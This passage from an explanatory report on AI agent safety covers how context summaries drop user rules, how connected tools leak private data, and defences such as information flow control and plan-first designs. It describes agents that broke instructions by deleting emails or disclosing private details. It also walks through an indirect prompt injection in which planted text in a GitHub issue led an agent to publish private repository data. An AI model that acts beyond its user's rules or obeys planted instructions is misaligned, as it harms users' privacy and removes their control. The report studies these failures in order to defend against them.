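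Chen also separated the effect of a missing rule from the effect of a long history. GLM-5.1 broke no rules with an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that left the rule out. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to zero. This is strong evidence that the missing rule caused the violations, although it comes from one model.

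The 60% also suggests that GLM-5.1 did well in the main test because it wrote good summaries, not because it was more careful. To check this, Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows the violation rate on the five tasks with company rules.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
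| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

Chen concludes that violations depend on the model that writes the summary and not on the agent. Every agent committed far fewer violations with GLM's summaries, which is good evidence that the summarising model matters. But the agent seems to matter too, since violation rates with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% to 93% across agents. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, so small differences in the table mean little.

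The effect of compaction also depended heavily on the kind of rule. Compaction raised violations of company rules by an average of 50 percentage points, with increases of 62 points for the ban on outside email and 67 for a rule that all email must be in English. The other four tasks involved norms that models also learn in training, and violations of these rose by an average of 6 points. The increase was 14 points for deleting data from a live database and zero for disclosing a customer's social security number.

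Compaction changes the context window but not the model's weights, so a norm learned in training can survive even if the summary omits it. A company's spending limit exists only in the context window. The overall figure of 30% depends on the mix of these two kinds of task, since (5 × 50 + 4 × 6) / 9 ≈ 30. A test of company rules alone would have given about 50%, and a test of trained norms alone about 6%. A safety test that used only familiar harmful requests could therefore miss most of the problem.

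Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. When the limit rose from 15 words to 300, the share of rules that survived increased from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. Repeated compaction increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

### When scores hold up but rules disappear

Salle and colleagues used stronger models on tasks that take hours. In one set of tasks, ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The task prompt forbids copying the original, using the internet, and submitting work derived from the original. These rules appear once, in the first message.

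On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93, and the thirtieth left out 2.65. Each summary draws on the one before, so a rule that disappears is unlikely to come back. Part of the increase is probably due to a change in which models the averages include. Claude Opus 4.6, which kept the most rules, summarised less often than the GPT models, so the averages for later summaries come mostly from models that lost more rules from the start.

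| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one | Average number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

The prompt for these summaries explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Newer models may write better summaries, but Salle and colleagues could not separate this effect from differences in training. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

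Task scores gave little sign that summarising had removed anything. The researchers varied the compaction trigger from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times, compared with two times or fewer at the highest. Both models' scores stayed about the same. But on PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce published research, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at the lowest setting and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

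Ordinary benchmarks don't reveal when a summary has dropped a safety instruction, because an agent can recover most of what it needs to finish a task from its files. If a summary omits how far the agent has got with a program, the agent can read the code it has written. But it can't recover a rule against using the internet this way unless it happened to write the rule down. Many benchmarks also score only the finished product, which may be good even if the agent broke a rule while making it.

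Salle and colleagues rescored runs on two of the benchmarks, giving zero to any run that had broken a rule. The ordinary scores stayed within 0.07 of the average for each task, however often the agent had compacted. The new scores were 0.03 below average in runs without compaction, 0.14 below after four to seven compactions, and 0.28 below after 32 or more. But longer runs have both more compactions and more opportunities to break a rule, so this comparison can't establish that compaction caused the drop.

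The team also examined 44 coding sessions with real users, who had given 269 instructions that still applied when compaction began. The next summaries lost 19% of these instructions. They lost 6% of those about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A second model that judged the same summaries put the overall loss at 24.5%.

### Does a missing rule lead to a violation?

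Salle and colleagues found much weaker evidence of harm than Wang or Chen. In ProgramBench, 10 of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule did so before any compaction. The comparison across all models covered only runs that had followed the rules up to the first compaction. In these runs, agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases where the summary had lost the rule and 0.3% of cases where the summary had kept it. In the coding sessions with real users, agents violated 29% of the lost instructions that came up again and 19% of the preserved ones. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

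The results are compatible because the studies' tasks differed in how likely they were to lead the agent to a forbidden action. Chen's final request always called for one, and Wang's agent was sorting emails for deletion with a delete tool available. Most steps in writing a program do not require the internet, so an agent can lose the rule against using it and never break that rule. Half of the lost instructions in the coding sessions never became relevant again. A missing rule is therefore most dangerous when the forbidden action is an obvious way to continue the task, as it was in Yue's inbox.

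### Keeping rules through a summary

The main remedies differ in where they keep the rule and in who has to recognise it as one.

| Remedy | Result | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Put the rule in a protected system message (Chen) | Compaction did not raise violations | Rules that a user gives during the session |
| Re-insert the rule after every summary (Chen) | Violations fell from 30% to 0% | Rules that the software has not identified |
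| Remind the agent once after the summary (Wang and colleagues) | Sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13 in 100 | The agent may not follow the reminder |
| Extract rules into a separate list (Wang and colleagues) | 90% to 95% of rules survived | Rules that the extractor skips |
| Enforce the rule in code | Not measured in these studies | Rules that a program cannot check |

Many agent frameworks do not compact the system message. Chen placed the same company rules in different parts of the context window and found that compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was in a memory and 33 when it came from a tool. Compaction did not raise violations when the rule was in the system message. Putting rules there works well when a developer knows them in advance, but Yue gave her instruction in an ordinary message during a session.

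Some products let users store rules in files that the software reloads. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, instructions in a project's main file persist through compaction. Rules that apply only to particular files enter the message history when the agent opens one of those files, and compaction summarises them with the rest of the history. Whether an instruction survives can therefore depend on where the user saved it.

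Re-insertion protects a rule wherever it first appeared in the session, because the software keeps an exact copy and adds it after each summary. In Chen's tests, the copy took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Re-insertion still worked when Chen added 15 irrelevant rules, and it did not make agents too cautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule stayed in its original place in the history.

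Chen's zero may not hold in long sessions, because each test ended with a single decision soon after the summary. Wang's agent received its reminder once, then worked through many more emails, and still deleted some in 13 sessions. Repeating the rule at intervals might help, but neither study tested that.

Re-insertion also requires the software to identify which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5 9B, read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting rule to a list, which the software attached to every summary. Agents then complied with the rules in 93% to 96% of cases, up from about 54% with the summary alone. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

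The extractor had a fairly easy task, because each test rule began with "For the rest of this session". Its instructions were to skip anything that applied only to the current task and to discard uncertain cases. "Don't action until I tell you to" refers to a particular inbox, so the extractor might well have skipped the kind of rule that prompted the research. Looser criteria would catch more of these rules but might also keep expired instructions, such as a request to wait for approval that the user has since given.

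In Slipstream, a system built by Chen and colleagues, the agent keeps working from its full history while another model writes the summary. A judge then checks whether the summary contains what the agent used in its next few steps. This improved accuracy on coding and browsing tasks by up to 8.8 percentage points. However, the check covered only about two to four steps on average, so it could miss the omission of a rule that became relevant an hour later.

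All these methods keep the rule in the model's context, but the model may still fail to follow it. Anthropic describes Claude Code's instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends a hook, a program that can block the model's tool calls. Wang's simulated mailbox had no such check and carried out every delete command immediately. If it had held each deletion until the user clicked a button, the agent could not have deleted anything without approval, even after the summary omitted the rule.

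## Connected tools and how to isolate them

Requiring the user to confirm every deletion works because deleting an email is plainly risky. But connected tools can also do harm through a series of calls that each look harmless. When an agent calls a tool, the result enters its context window and can influence every later call. For example, an agent that can read a calendar and send email can mail a private entry to a colleague, though neither tool could leak the entry on its own.

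### A rescheduled meeting reveals a medical appointment

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, give the example of an agent that resolves scheduling conflicts, with tools to list calendar events, change an event and send an email. A user adds "STD treatment appointment" to their calendar at noon the next day, when they already have a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 pm and the user agrees. The agent then moves the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email about the change that reveals details of the appointment.

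Nobody attacked the agent, and all three tools worked as designed. The leak came from the model, which had the appointment's title in its context window when it wrote the email. The user's approval did not prevent the leak, because the user had agreed to a new time and never saw the email's wording. The car standard's freedom from interference would not cover this case either, since no element failed.

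The example is invented, but real agents behave in similar ways. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which agents shared too much private information during routine tasks. Prompting models to protect privacy reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Automatic email is a convenience feature in a calendar product, because the agent could move a meeting and leave the user to tell the other attendees. Each such feature adds new combinations of tools. An agent with four tools that return private data and three that send data elsewhere has 12 pairs that could leak data, and one more sending tool adds four more. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents, makes adding tools easy. Doshi and colleagues warn that the tools can then interact in ways that are hard to anticipate.

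### A leak between code repositories

Combined tools are more dangerous when some of the text they return comes from strangers. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document, and an agent that reads it follows the instructions as if they came from its user.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates such a leak on GitHub, a site where developers store code in public or private repositories. Anyone can report a problem with a public repository, and the researchers planted instructions in one such report. They asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look through the reports. The agent read data from the user's private repositories and published some of it in the public one, including the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

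The tools themselves were trustworthy. Invariant Labs, which sells products for detecting such leaks, said the problem came from the design of agent systems rather than a flaw in GitHub's server code, so GitHub could not fix it alone. Invariant Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session. This limit would have stopped the leak, but it would also stop an agent from copying a bug fix between two of a user's projects.

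GitHub (2025) later began scanning tool calls for secrets, such as login credentials, when the calls involve public repositories. A scanner can recognise a credential by its format, but it would be much less likely to recognise that a salary or a plan to move abroad is private.

### A leak at an analytics supplier

A connected service can also lose data without any mistake by a model. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to analyse how people used the website where developers manage their access to OpenAI's models. On November 9, 2025, Mixpanel discovered that an intruder had exported some of its customers' data.

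According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. Most of those affected were developers, but OpenAI later clarified that they also included a limited number of ChatGPT users. The company warned that criminals could use the information to write convincing fraudulent messages.

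OpenAI's products kept running after it removed Mixpanel, so the analytics were clearly optional. The leak would not have happened without them, which makes it an interaction failure in the broad sense, although it disrupted no function inside the product. The damage was limited because the stolen data contained no chats, passwords or payment details. Restricting the data sent to a supplier limits what the supplier can lose, and this simple form of isolation needs no new technology.

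### What carries over from aircraft and cars

Much of the engineering used in aircraft and cars also works for the software around a language model. Developers can run each tool as a separate process with its own memory and time limit, so that a crash in the search tool does not also crash the payment tool. They can also restrict permissions, for example by letting an agent read a calendar but not change it. Coding agents often run commands in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, because developers must configure it for each new capability.

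None of these measures divides up the context window. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, explains that an agent's software stores the conversation as separate messages from the developer, the user, the model and the tools. At each step, the software joins these messages into a single string of text and gives it to the model. The string keeps the markers between messages, and a model can be trained to give the developer's rules more weight than a web page, but this learned tendency can fail. Nothing like a car's memory protection unit checks whether a sentence from a web page has influenced the next tool call.

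Di Vito's test for partitioning in aircraft computers is that other programs must not change a program's results. A developer could apply it to the calendar agent by deleting the medical appointment from the context window and checking whether the email to Bob changed. In Doshi's example it would, which shows how far an agent is from being partitioned. However, enforcing the test strictly would make most agents useless. Costa and colleagues point out that it would amount to banning any tool with publicly visible effects once the agent had used a tool that may read secret data.

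Under ARINC 653, engineers declare every channel between partitions in advance, but an agent chooses its next tool call while it works. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, describes a general trade-off between flexibility and security. An agent with a few known tools, a fixed order of work and no outside data gives an attacker little to exploit, but it can do much less.

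### From possible harms to rules

Before developers can build a boundary, they need to know which information flows it must block. Doshi and colleagues identify these flows with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from aviation and other high-risk fields that looks for hazards in how components interact as well as in how they fail.

For the calendar agent, the analysis starts with the people it affects, the user and the other attendees. The user values privacy and the attendees value prompt notice, so the possible losses are a leak and a late notification. The developers then ask which of the agent's actions could cause each loss, and write requirements against the ones worth preventing. Notification emails should contain only essential event details unless the user authorises more, and the agent should promptly tell every other attendee about a change.

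Words like "essential" and "promptly" are too vague for a program to check, so Doshi and colleagues turn the requirements into stricter rules. No email may contain details of an event, or anything derived from them, if its recipient is not attending that event. Each change to an event must be directly followed by one email to every attendee. Under these rules, the agent can tell Bob the new time of the meeting, because he is attending it, but not the title of the appointment.

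Software outside the agent would then sort possible actions into four tiers.

| Tier | Effect | Example in the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses the action | Sending private details by email |
| Mustlist | Requires the action | Emailing each attendee once after a change |
| Allowlist | Permits the action without asking | The first notification to each attendee after a change |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | Including private information in an email |

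Doshi and colleagues list emails containing private details under both the blocklist and user confirmation. A developer would have to choose one, or block such emails by default and allow them only if the user explicitly agrees.

Rules about the order of tool calls are easier to enforce than rules about content because the software only has to check which tools the agent has used. The strictest rule Doshi and colleagues suggest would ban all email after the agent has listed the calendar's events. But the agent has to look at the calendar to find a conflict, so this rule would clash with another safety rule, the mustlist, by blocking the notifications it requires. Less restrictive options include hiding unrelated events before the model writes the email, or allowing only messages based on an approved template.

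### What the formal model checked

Doshi and colleagues tested their rules in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. Their model represents the steps an agent takes, the tools it calls and the messages that pass between them, with labels for secrecy and trustworthiness. Alloy checks every possible sequence of steps, up to a set length, for any that break a rule.

Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an outside email, but it found none with the rules and required confirmations in place. It still found safe sequences in which the agent created an event, moved it and told the participants, so the rules had not blocked everything.

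This result shows that the rules are consistent and sufficient for the system as described, but it does not cover longer sequences. The model also assumed the labels were correct, so it did not test what happens when a private event carries a public label. The test did not involve a language model, and the researchers had not yet built the software that would intercept a real agent's calls. They left measuring lost usefulness and the number of confirmation requests to future work.

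### Labels that follow the data

Enforcing Doshi's first rule requires tracking private information after the agent has read it. Information flow control does this by attaching a label to each piece of data and passing the label on to anything derived from it. Costa and colleagues built the FIDES system on this principle. One of its labels records who may read a piece of data, and data derived from two sources may go only to people allowed to read both.

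Applied to the calendar, the work meeting would have the label {user, Bob} and the appointment {user}. After the agent has read both events, its context window has the label

{user, Bob} ∩ {user} = {user}

Bob is not in this set, so the software blocks any email to him that the model writes from this context. That prevents the leak, but it also blocks a harmless message saying only that the meeting has moved to 3 pm. The software can't determine which parts of the context influenced the model's text, so it has to treat all of them as influences.

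A second label records whether data is trusted. Anything that outsiders could have written is untrusted, and so is any text produced partly from untrusted data. An agent may take an action with serious consequences only if the decision came from trusted data. In the GitHub case, the planted report would have made the context untrusted, and the software could have blocked any publishing after that.

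Labels tend to spread until they block much of an agent's work, a problem known as label creep. If an agent makes 20 tool calls and reads something sensitive on the fifth, the last 16 calls carry the sensitive label. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated the problem without a language model. They divided tasks among several agents, so that one could handle sensitive data while the others' contexts stayed free of it.

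Direct links between agents reduced the spread of labels, because a message that passes through an intermediary also leaves its labels on the intermediary. But linking every pair takes 10 links for five agents and 190 for 20, and the security software has to monitor them all. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped. No arrangement completely stopped the labels from spreading, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that these systems also need safe ways to relax a label.

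When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context, FIDES keeps the data out of the context by storing it in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents. If the model needs information from the hidden data, it can query a separate, quarantined model that has no tools.

Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model reads the emails and can answer only yes or no, which leaves almost no room for a planted instruction. If the answer is yes, the model extracts the time and participants into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. A calendar agent could similarly learn that noon is taken without learning why. Costa and colleagues did not include restricted answers in their main experiments,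 and they hid data only when it was untrusted, not when it was private.

### Planning before reading untrusted data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL goes further by making the agent plan its work before it reads any outside data. It builds on a proposal that the software developer Simon Willison made in 2023. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program that specifies which tools to call and in what order.
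2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. If a step requires reading outside text, such as summarising a document, a quarantined model does it and returns the result to the interpreter.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the data's tags against the security policy.

The planning model never sees the documents, so an instruction planted in one can't add a step to the program. This restores something like the fixed channels of an aircraft computer, except that each request gets its own set.

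A fixed plan does not protect the data that passes through it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which the quarantined model takes the recipient's address from an untrusted email. The tag marks the address as untrusted, but the policy checks only the subject and the body, so a misleading email could still determine where the message goes. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes an extension that checks rules about the order of calls before the plan runs, but calls that follow those rules could still use the wrong address.

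Outside data can also affect which branch of a plan the agent follows. A plan might tell Bob that the meeting has moved "for medical reasons" if the new event is at a clinic, and give no reason otherwise. Both messages could be written in advance and contain no text from the calendar, but the choice between them would still reveal private information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that for some plans, it is not enough to tag copied data without also tagging the decisions based on it.

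CaMeL might not prevent Doshi's leak. It assumes that the user's request is safe for the planning model to read, and if the request mentions the appointment, the planning model could itself write the title into the email. FIDES has a similar weakness by default because it labels the user's messages as trusted and public. Both systems could block the leak only if somebody marked that part of the request as private.

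Agents that are safe alone can also be unsafe when connected. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, one to read a database, one to send messages and one to coordinate. Planted text in the database could not affect the database agent's plan or the coordinator's. But the coordinator included that text in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent private data to an outside address. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

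### Protection gained and tasks lost

These designs measurably reduce an agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a standard test with 97 ordinary tasks and a set of planted instructions. An agent running GPT-4o carried out 152 of the attacks without protection and none with security checks. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

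| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Workplace chat | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Adding checks to an ordinary agent halved the number of tasks it completed. FIDES recovered some of them by hiding data, but its completion rate was still about 34 percentage points below the unprotected agent's. On travel tasks, it did worse than the ordinary agent with checks, because the rules already allowed most travel tools and GPT-4o sometimes handled the variables badly. With o1, a model better at reasoning, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

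Some of the losses are unavoidable. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what the checks are supposed to prevent. The software can't distinguish a bill that the user wants to pay from one that a criminal has put in the folder.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models on 112 professional tasks. It reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. In some runs, a tool that had no data for the requested dates returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued without detecting the mismatch.

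On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, the average rate of successful attacks fell from 12.9% without protection to 0.2% with CaMeL and zero with multi-CaMeL. The rate without protection varied widely between models. It was 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and zero for GPT-5.5, so CaMeL had no measurable benefit for GPT-5.5 in this test. CaMeL would help such a model only against attacks that the test did not include. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large study in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model.

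The results for *SPA* (2026), another system that plans first, help separate the benefit of planning from the benefit of labels. With planning alone, 4 of 949 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 53.0% of ordinary tasks. Adding label checks (information flow control) stopped the remaining four attacks but reduced completion to 29.0%. The checks halted about 53% of runs, usually because a plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data.

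How many tasks an agent completes depends a lot on what it does after the software blocks a call. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that suggests a permitted way to continue. In one test, none of 720 attacks on the system succeeded, and it completed 64.2% to 76.7% of tasks, depending on the model and settings. In another test, removing the suggestions reduced one model's completion rate to 35.0% but did not change security.

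Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because the right next step depends on what appears on it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a plan with branches for everything it expected to see. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for plans on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading unprotected ones.

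Shim and colleagues studied leaks of private data rather than planted instructions, so their work is more relevant to the calendar example. Their system, FlowSeal, labels private records by source and checks every attempt to write or share data. In one test, another party pretended to collaborate while trying to extract private information, and FlowSeal reduced leaks from 52.2% to 0.5%. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. Leaks did not fall to zero in every test, and the system still relies on a language model to judge whether a proposed message reveals a protected record.

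Figures from different studies are not directly comparable, because the tasks, models and attacks all differ. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, also found that researchers had rarely tested defences against attackers who adapt to them. A formal guarantee does not depend on a list of known attacks, but it holds only if the labels and policies are right.

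### Who supplies the labels

Most email and calendar systems do not label their contents as private or untrusted, so somebody has to add the labels or write software that infers them. Doshi and colleagues consider this one of the main obstacles to information flow control. Labelling by hand takes a lot of work, and automatic labelling makes mistakes. An event called "STD treatment appointment" is easy to recognise as private, but "Noon with Dr Lee" could be a clinic visit or a meeting with a colleague.

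If a private event is mislabeled as public, the software lets it through, and every later check works as designed but relies on the wrong label. Mislabeling a public event as private is safer, but it prevents the agent from telling people about the event. Users are more likely to notice this mistake and may respond by loosening the rules.

AgentDojo has no labels, so to test FIDES, Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. No attack succeeded, but these labels were nearly ideal. A company deploying an agent has no list of future attacks to base its labels on, so the checks would probably stop fewer attacks in a real deployment.

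Doshi and colleagues propose requiring every MCP tool to have labels stating what it can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. A label could also be "unsure", in which case the system would ask the user. MCP currently makes such descriptions optional and advises developers not to trust them. A company can probably rely on labels for tools it wrote itself, but a tool from an open marketplace might be falsely labelled harmless. Doshi and colleagues suggest using only trusted suppliers or having someone certify the labels.

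Correct labels do not guarantee a sensible decision either. One of the banking tasks asked the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were untrusted and therefore hidden, so the agent picked out a large payment by its amount and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. This broke no rule, because the amounts were trusted.

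### Why people stop reading approval requests

When labels are uncertain, most designs ask the user, which works only if the user reads the question. Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" when people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most requests are for routine commands, so the high approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness. If one command in 50 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%.

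Tests with commands known to be dangerous are more informative. According to Hyrax, a blog that summarises Anthropic's results, human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and missed the other 116. Its performance did not decline during a session. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default instead of manual approval, so independent tests would be useful.

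Survey evidence suggests that even careful developers often approve agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The most common type approved this way was access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, at 36%.

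Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who did not (43%). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but the survey doesn't support the idea that warning people about risks will make them read more carefully. In another study of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), participants described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

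The requests themselves are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not give enough information. Requests usually show the command the agent would run, not its effect on the user's files, so a request to run a setup script looks routine even if the script deletes a folder.

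The four tiers that Doshi and colleagues propose would reduce the number of permission requests. If a calendar agent needed permission for every call, moving a meeting with three other attendees would take five approvals: one to list the events, one to change the meeting and three to send the emails. Ten changes in a session would produce 50 requests, and at 50 requests Anthropic's testers were blocking only about 5% of dangerous commands. With the tiers, ordinary notifications would need no approval, and the user would see a request only when an email contained something private.

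A confirmation request could also be more specific. Instead of "Send email to Bob?", which gives the user no reason to hesitate, the software could say "This email mentions an appointment that Bob is not attending." It can only do this if the appointment is labeled correctly. If the label is wrong, the software treats the email as an ordinary notification and sends it to Bob without asking the user.

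## How often these failures happen

There is no reliable figure for how often convenience features cause safety failures in everyday use. Researchers have measured related quantities, which are easy to confuse. In one car, at least 85% of features depended on another feature. In one large web program, interactions between features caused about 5% of reported faults. In experiments on language models, adding a feature sometimes raised the failure rate by tens of percentage points. None of these figures is a rate per car, flight or chat session.

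### How many features depend on one another

*Why Feature Dependencies Challenge the Requirements Engineering of Automotive Systems* (Vogelsang and Fuhrmann, 2017) analysed 94 driving dynamics and driver assistance features, built from 325 functions, in the software design of a future BMW sports utility vehicle. A feature counted as dependent on another if any of its functions received data from one of the other's functions. Of the 94 features, 81 depended on at least one other, and only nine had no links in either direction. An earlier study of a truck with 55 features found links for at least 69% of them.

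The BMW design contained 1,451 dependencies among 94 features, or about one in six of the 8,742 possible (94 × 93, counting each direction separately). The median feature depended on three others, but one depended on 48, and one influenced 53.

Four BMW experts then reviewed a sample of the links in their own areas. They had not known about 58% of them, but they could find a technical explanation for most of those. One reason they did not know about them was that engineers did not write down links between features that already worked well together.

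A dependency means only that one feature can influence another, which is often intentional. Atlee's example is cruise control that responds to speed limits, bends and traffic, and so needs data from other features. She also describes unplanned but harmless interactions, such as the one between caller ID and call screening.

Counting dependencies can also miss dangerous interactions. Vogelsang and Fuhrmann left out pairs of features that only shared a function, because the design did not show whether one affected the other. Their method also could not detect links through the outside world, as when one feature changes the car's speed and another responds to the change. They did not study entertainment features such as Tesla's Boombox, which could conflict with the pedestrian alert without sending it any data.

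### What share of software faults come from interactions

The clearest figure comes from Drupal, website-building software that is not safety-critical. *Variability Testing in the Wild*, by Sánchez, Segura and colleagues, examined two years of bug reports on 47 Drupal modules, treating each module as a feature. It attributed 160 of the 3,392 faults in one version, or 4.7%, to interactions between features. Of those 160 faults, 132 required two features to interact, 25 required three, and 3 required four.

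To find interactions, the researchers searched each module's bug reports for the names of other modules. This produced 434 candidates, of which they discarded 274 after reading the reports. The search would have missed any interaction where the report didn't name the second module. They also tried searching for words such as "conflict" and "break", which had worked in a study of operating systems, but this found no interactions in Drupal.

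Bug reports can also make ordinary faults look like interactions. In *Feature Interaction Faults Revisited*, Garvin and Cohen (2011) examined the code behind hundreds of faults in two open-source systems. Of the 28 faults that appeared to be interactions, only three met their criterion. If the same proportion held for Drupal, its 160 interaction faults would fall to about 17, or 0.5% of all its faults. The systems and coding rules differ too much for this to be a reliable estimate, but it shows how strongly the count depends on the definition of an interaction fault.

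Some higher figures come from samples that include only faults that depend on a product's settings. *A Variability Fault Localization Approach for Software Product Lines* (2021) describes a database of 98 such bugs, 57 of which (58%) involved two to five features. This figure can't be compared with Drupal's 4.7% because the database excludes the many bugs that occur whatever the settings.

### What recall and incident statistics leave out

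Statistics on recalls and AI incidents cover more serious failures, but none of the collections described here counts interaction failures separately. *Applying STAMP Framework to Analyze Automotive Recalls* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2014), a study for the US Department of Transportation, comes close. It started with 1,892 recalls of light vehicles from model years 2002 to 2013 and kept 315 that involved electronic control systems. Its scope explicitly included unsafe interactions between a control system and other parts of the vehicle.

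The study classified each recall by the hazard, the control action that went wrong, the system involved and the cause. Airbag and other restraint problems were the most common hazard, with 88 recalls, and in 197 recalls the car failed to take an action needed for safety. But the study put failed components and unsafe interactions in one list, and it did not record whether an optional feature was involved. Entertainment was not among the 21 electronic systems it covered.

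News coverage of recalls often uses a simpler rule. WardsAuto's *Software-Related Recalls and Auto Industry's Ongoing Evolution* counts a recall as software-related if the description or the remedy mentions "software". There have been more than 1,000 such recalls since 1994, and they have recently made up nearly 15% of all recalls. This rule can't distinguish interactions between features from programming mistakes, or even from mechanical problems that a software update works around. WardsAuto also reports that recalls over faulty rear-camera software covered more than 1.3 million vehicles in 2023 and that poor integration with entertainment software was a common cause, but it doesn't give the number of recalls with that cause.

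Wallace and Kuhn's *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software* covers 383 software recalls of medical devices between 1983 and 1997 and classifies 342 of them by fault type. Logic errors made up 43%, calculation errors 24% and interface errors 2%. Interaction failures could also fall outside the interface group. The logic group included unexpected behaviour when two or more conditions occurred together, and the "other" group (3%) included problems with shared resources such as memory. A further 6% came from changes whose effects developers had not examined. If interaction failures could belong to any of these groups except calculation, they could make up anywhere from zero to 54% of the classified recalls.

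AI incident databases have the same problem. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of breakdown between people and AI systems, with some incidents in more than one. In the most common kind, with 261 incidents, the system went beyond what the user had asked. The categories describe what a person could see, stop or undo, not why the system misbehaved. Summer Yue's deleted emails are listed under "intervention or handoff failure" because her commands did not stop the agent, and they would be listed there whether or not compaction had removed her original instruction.

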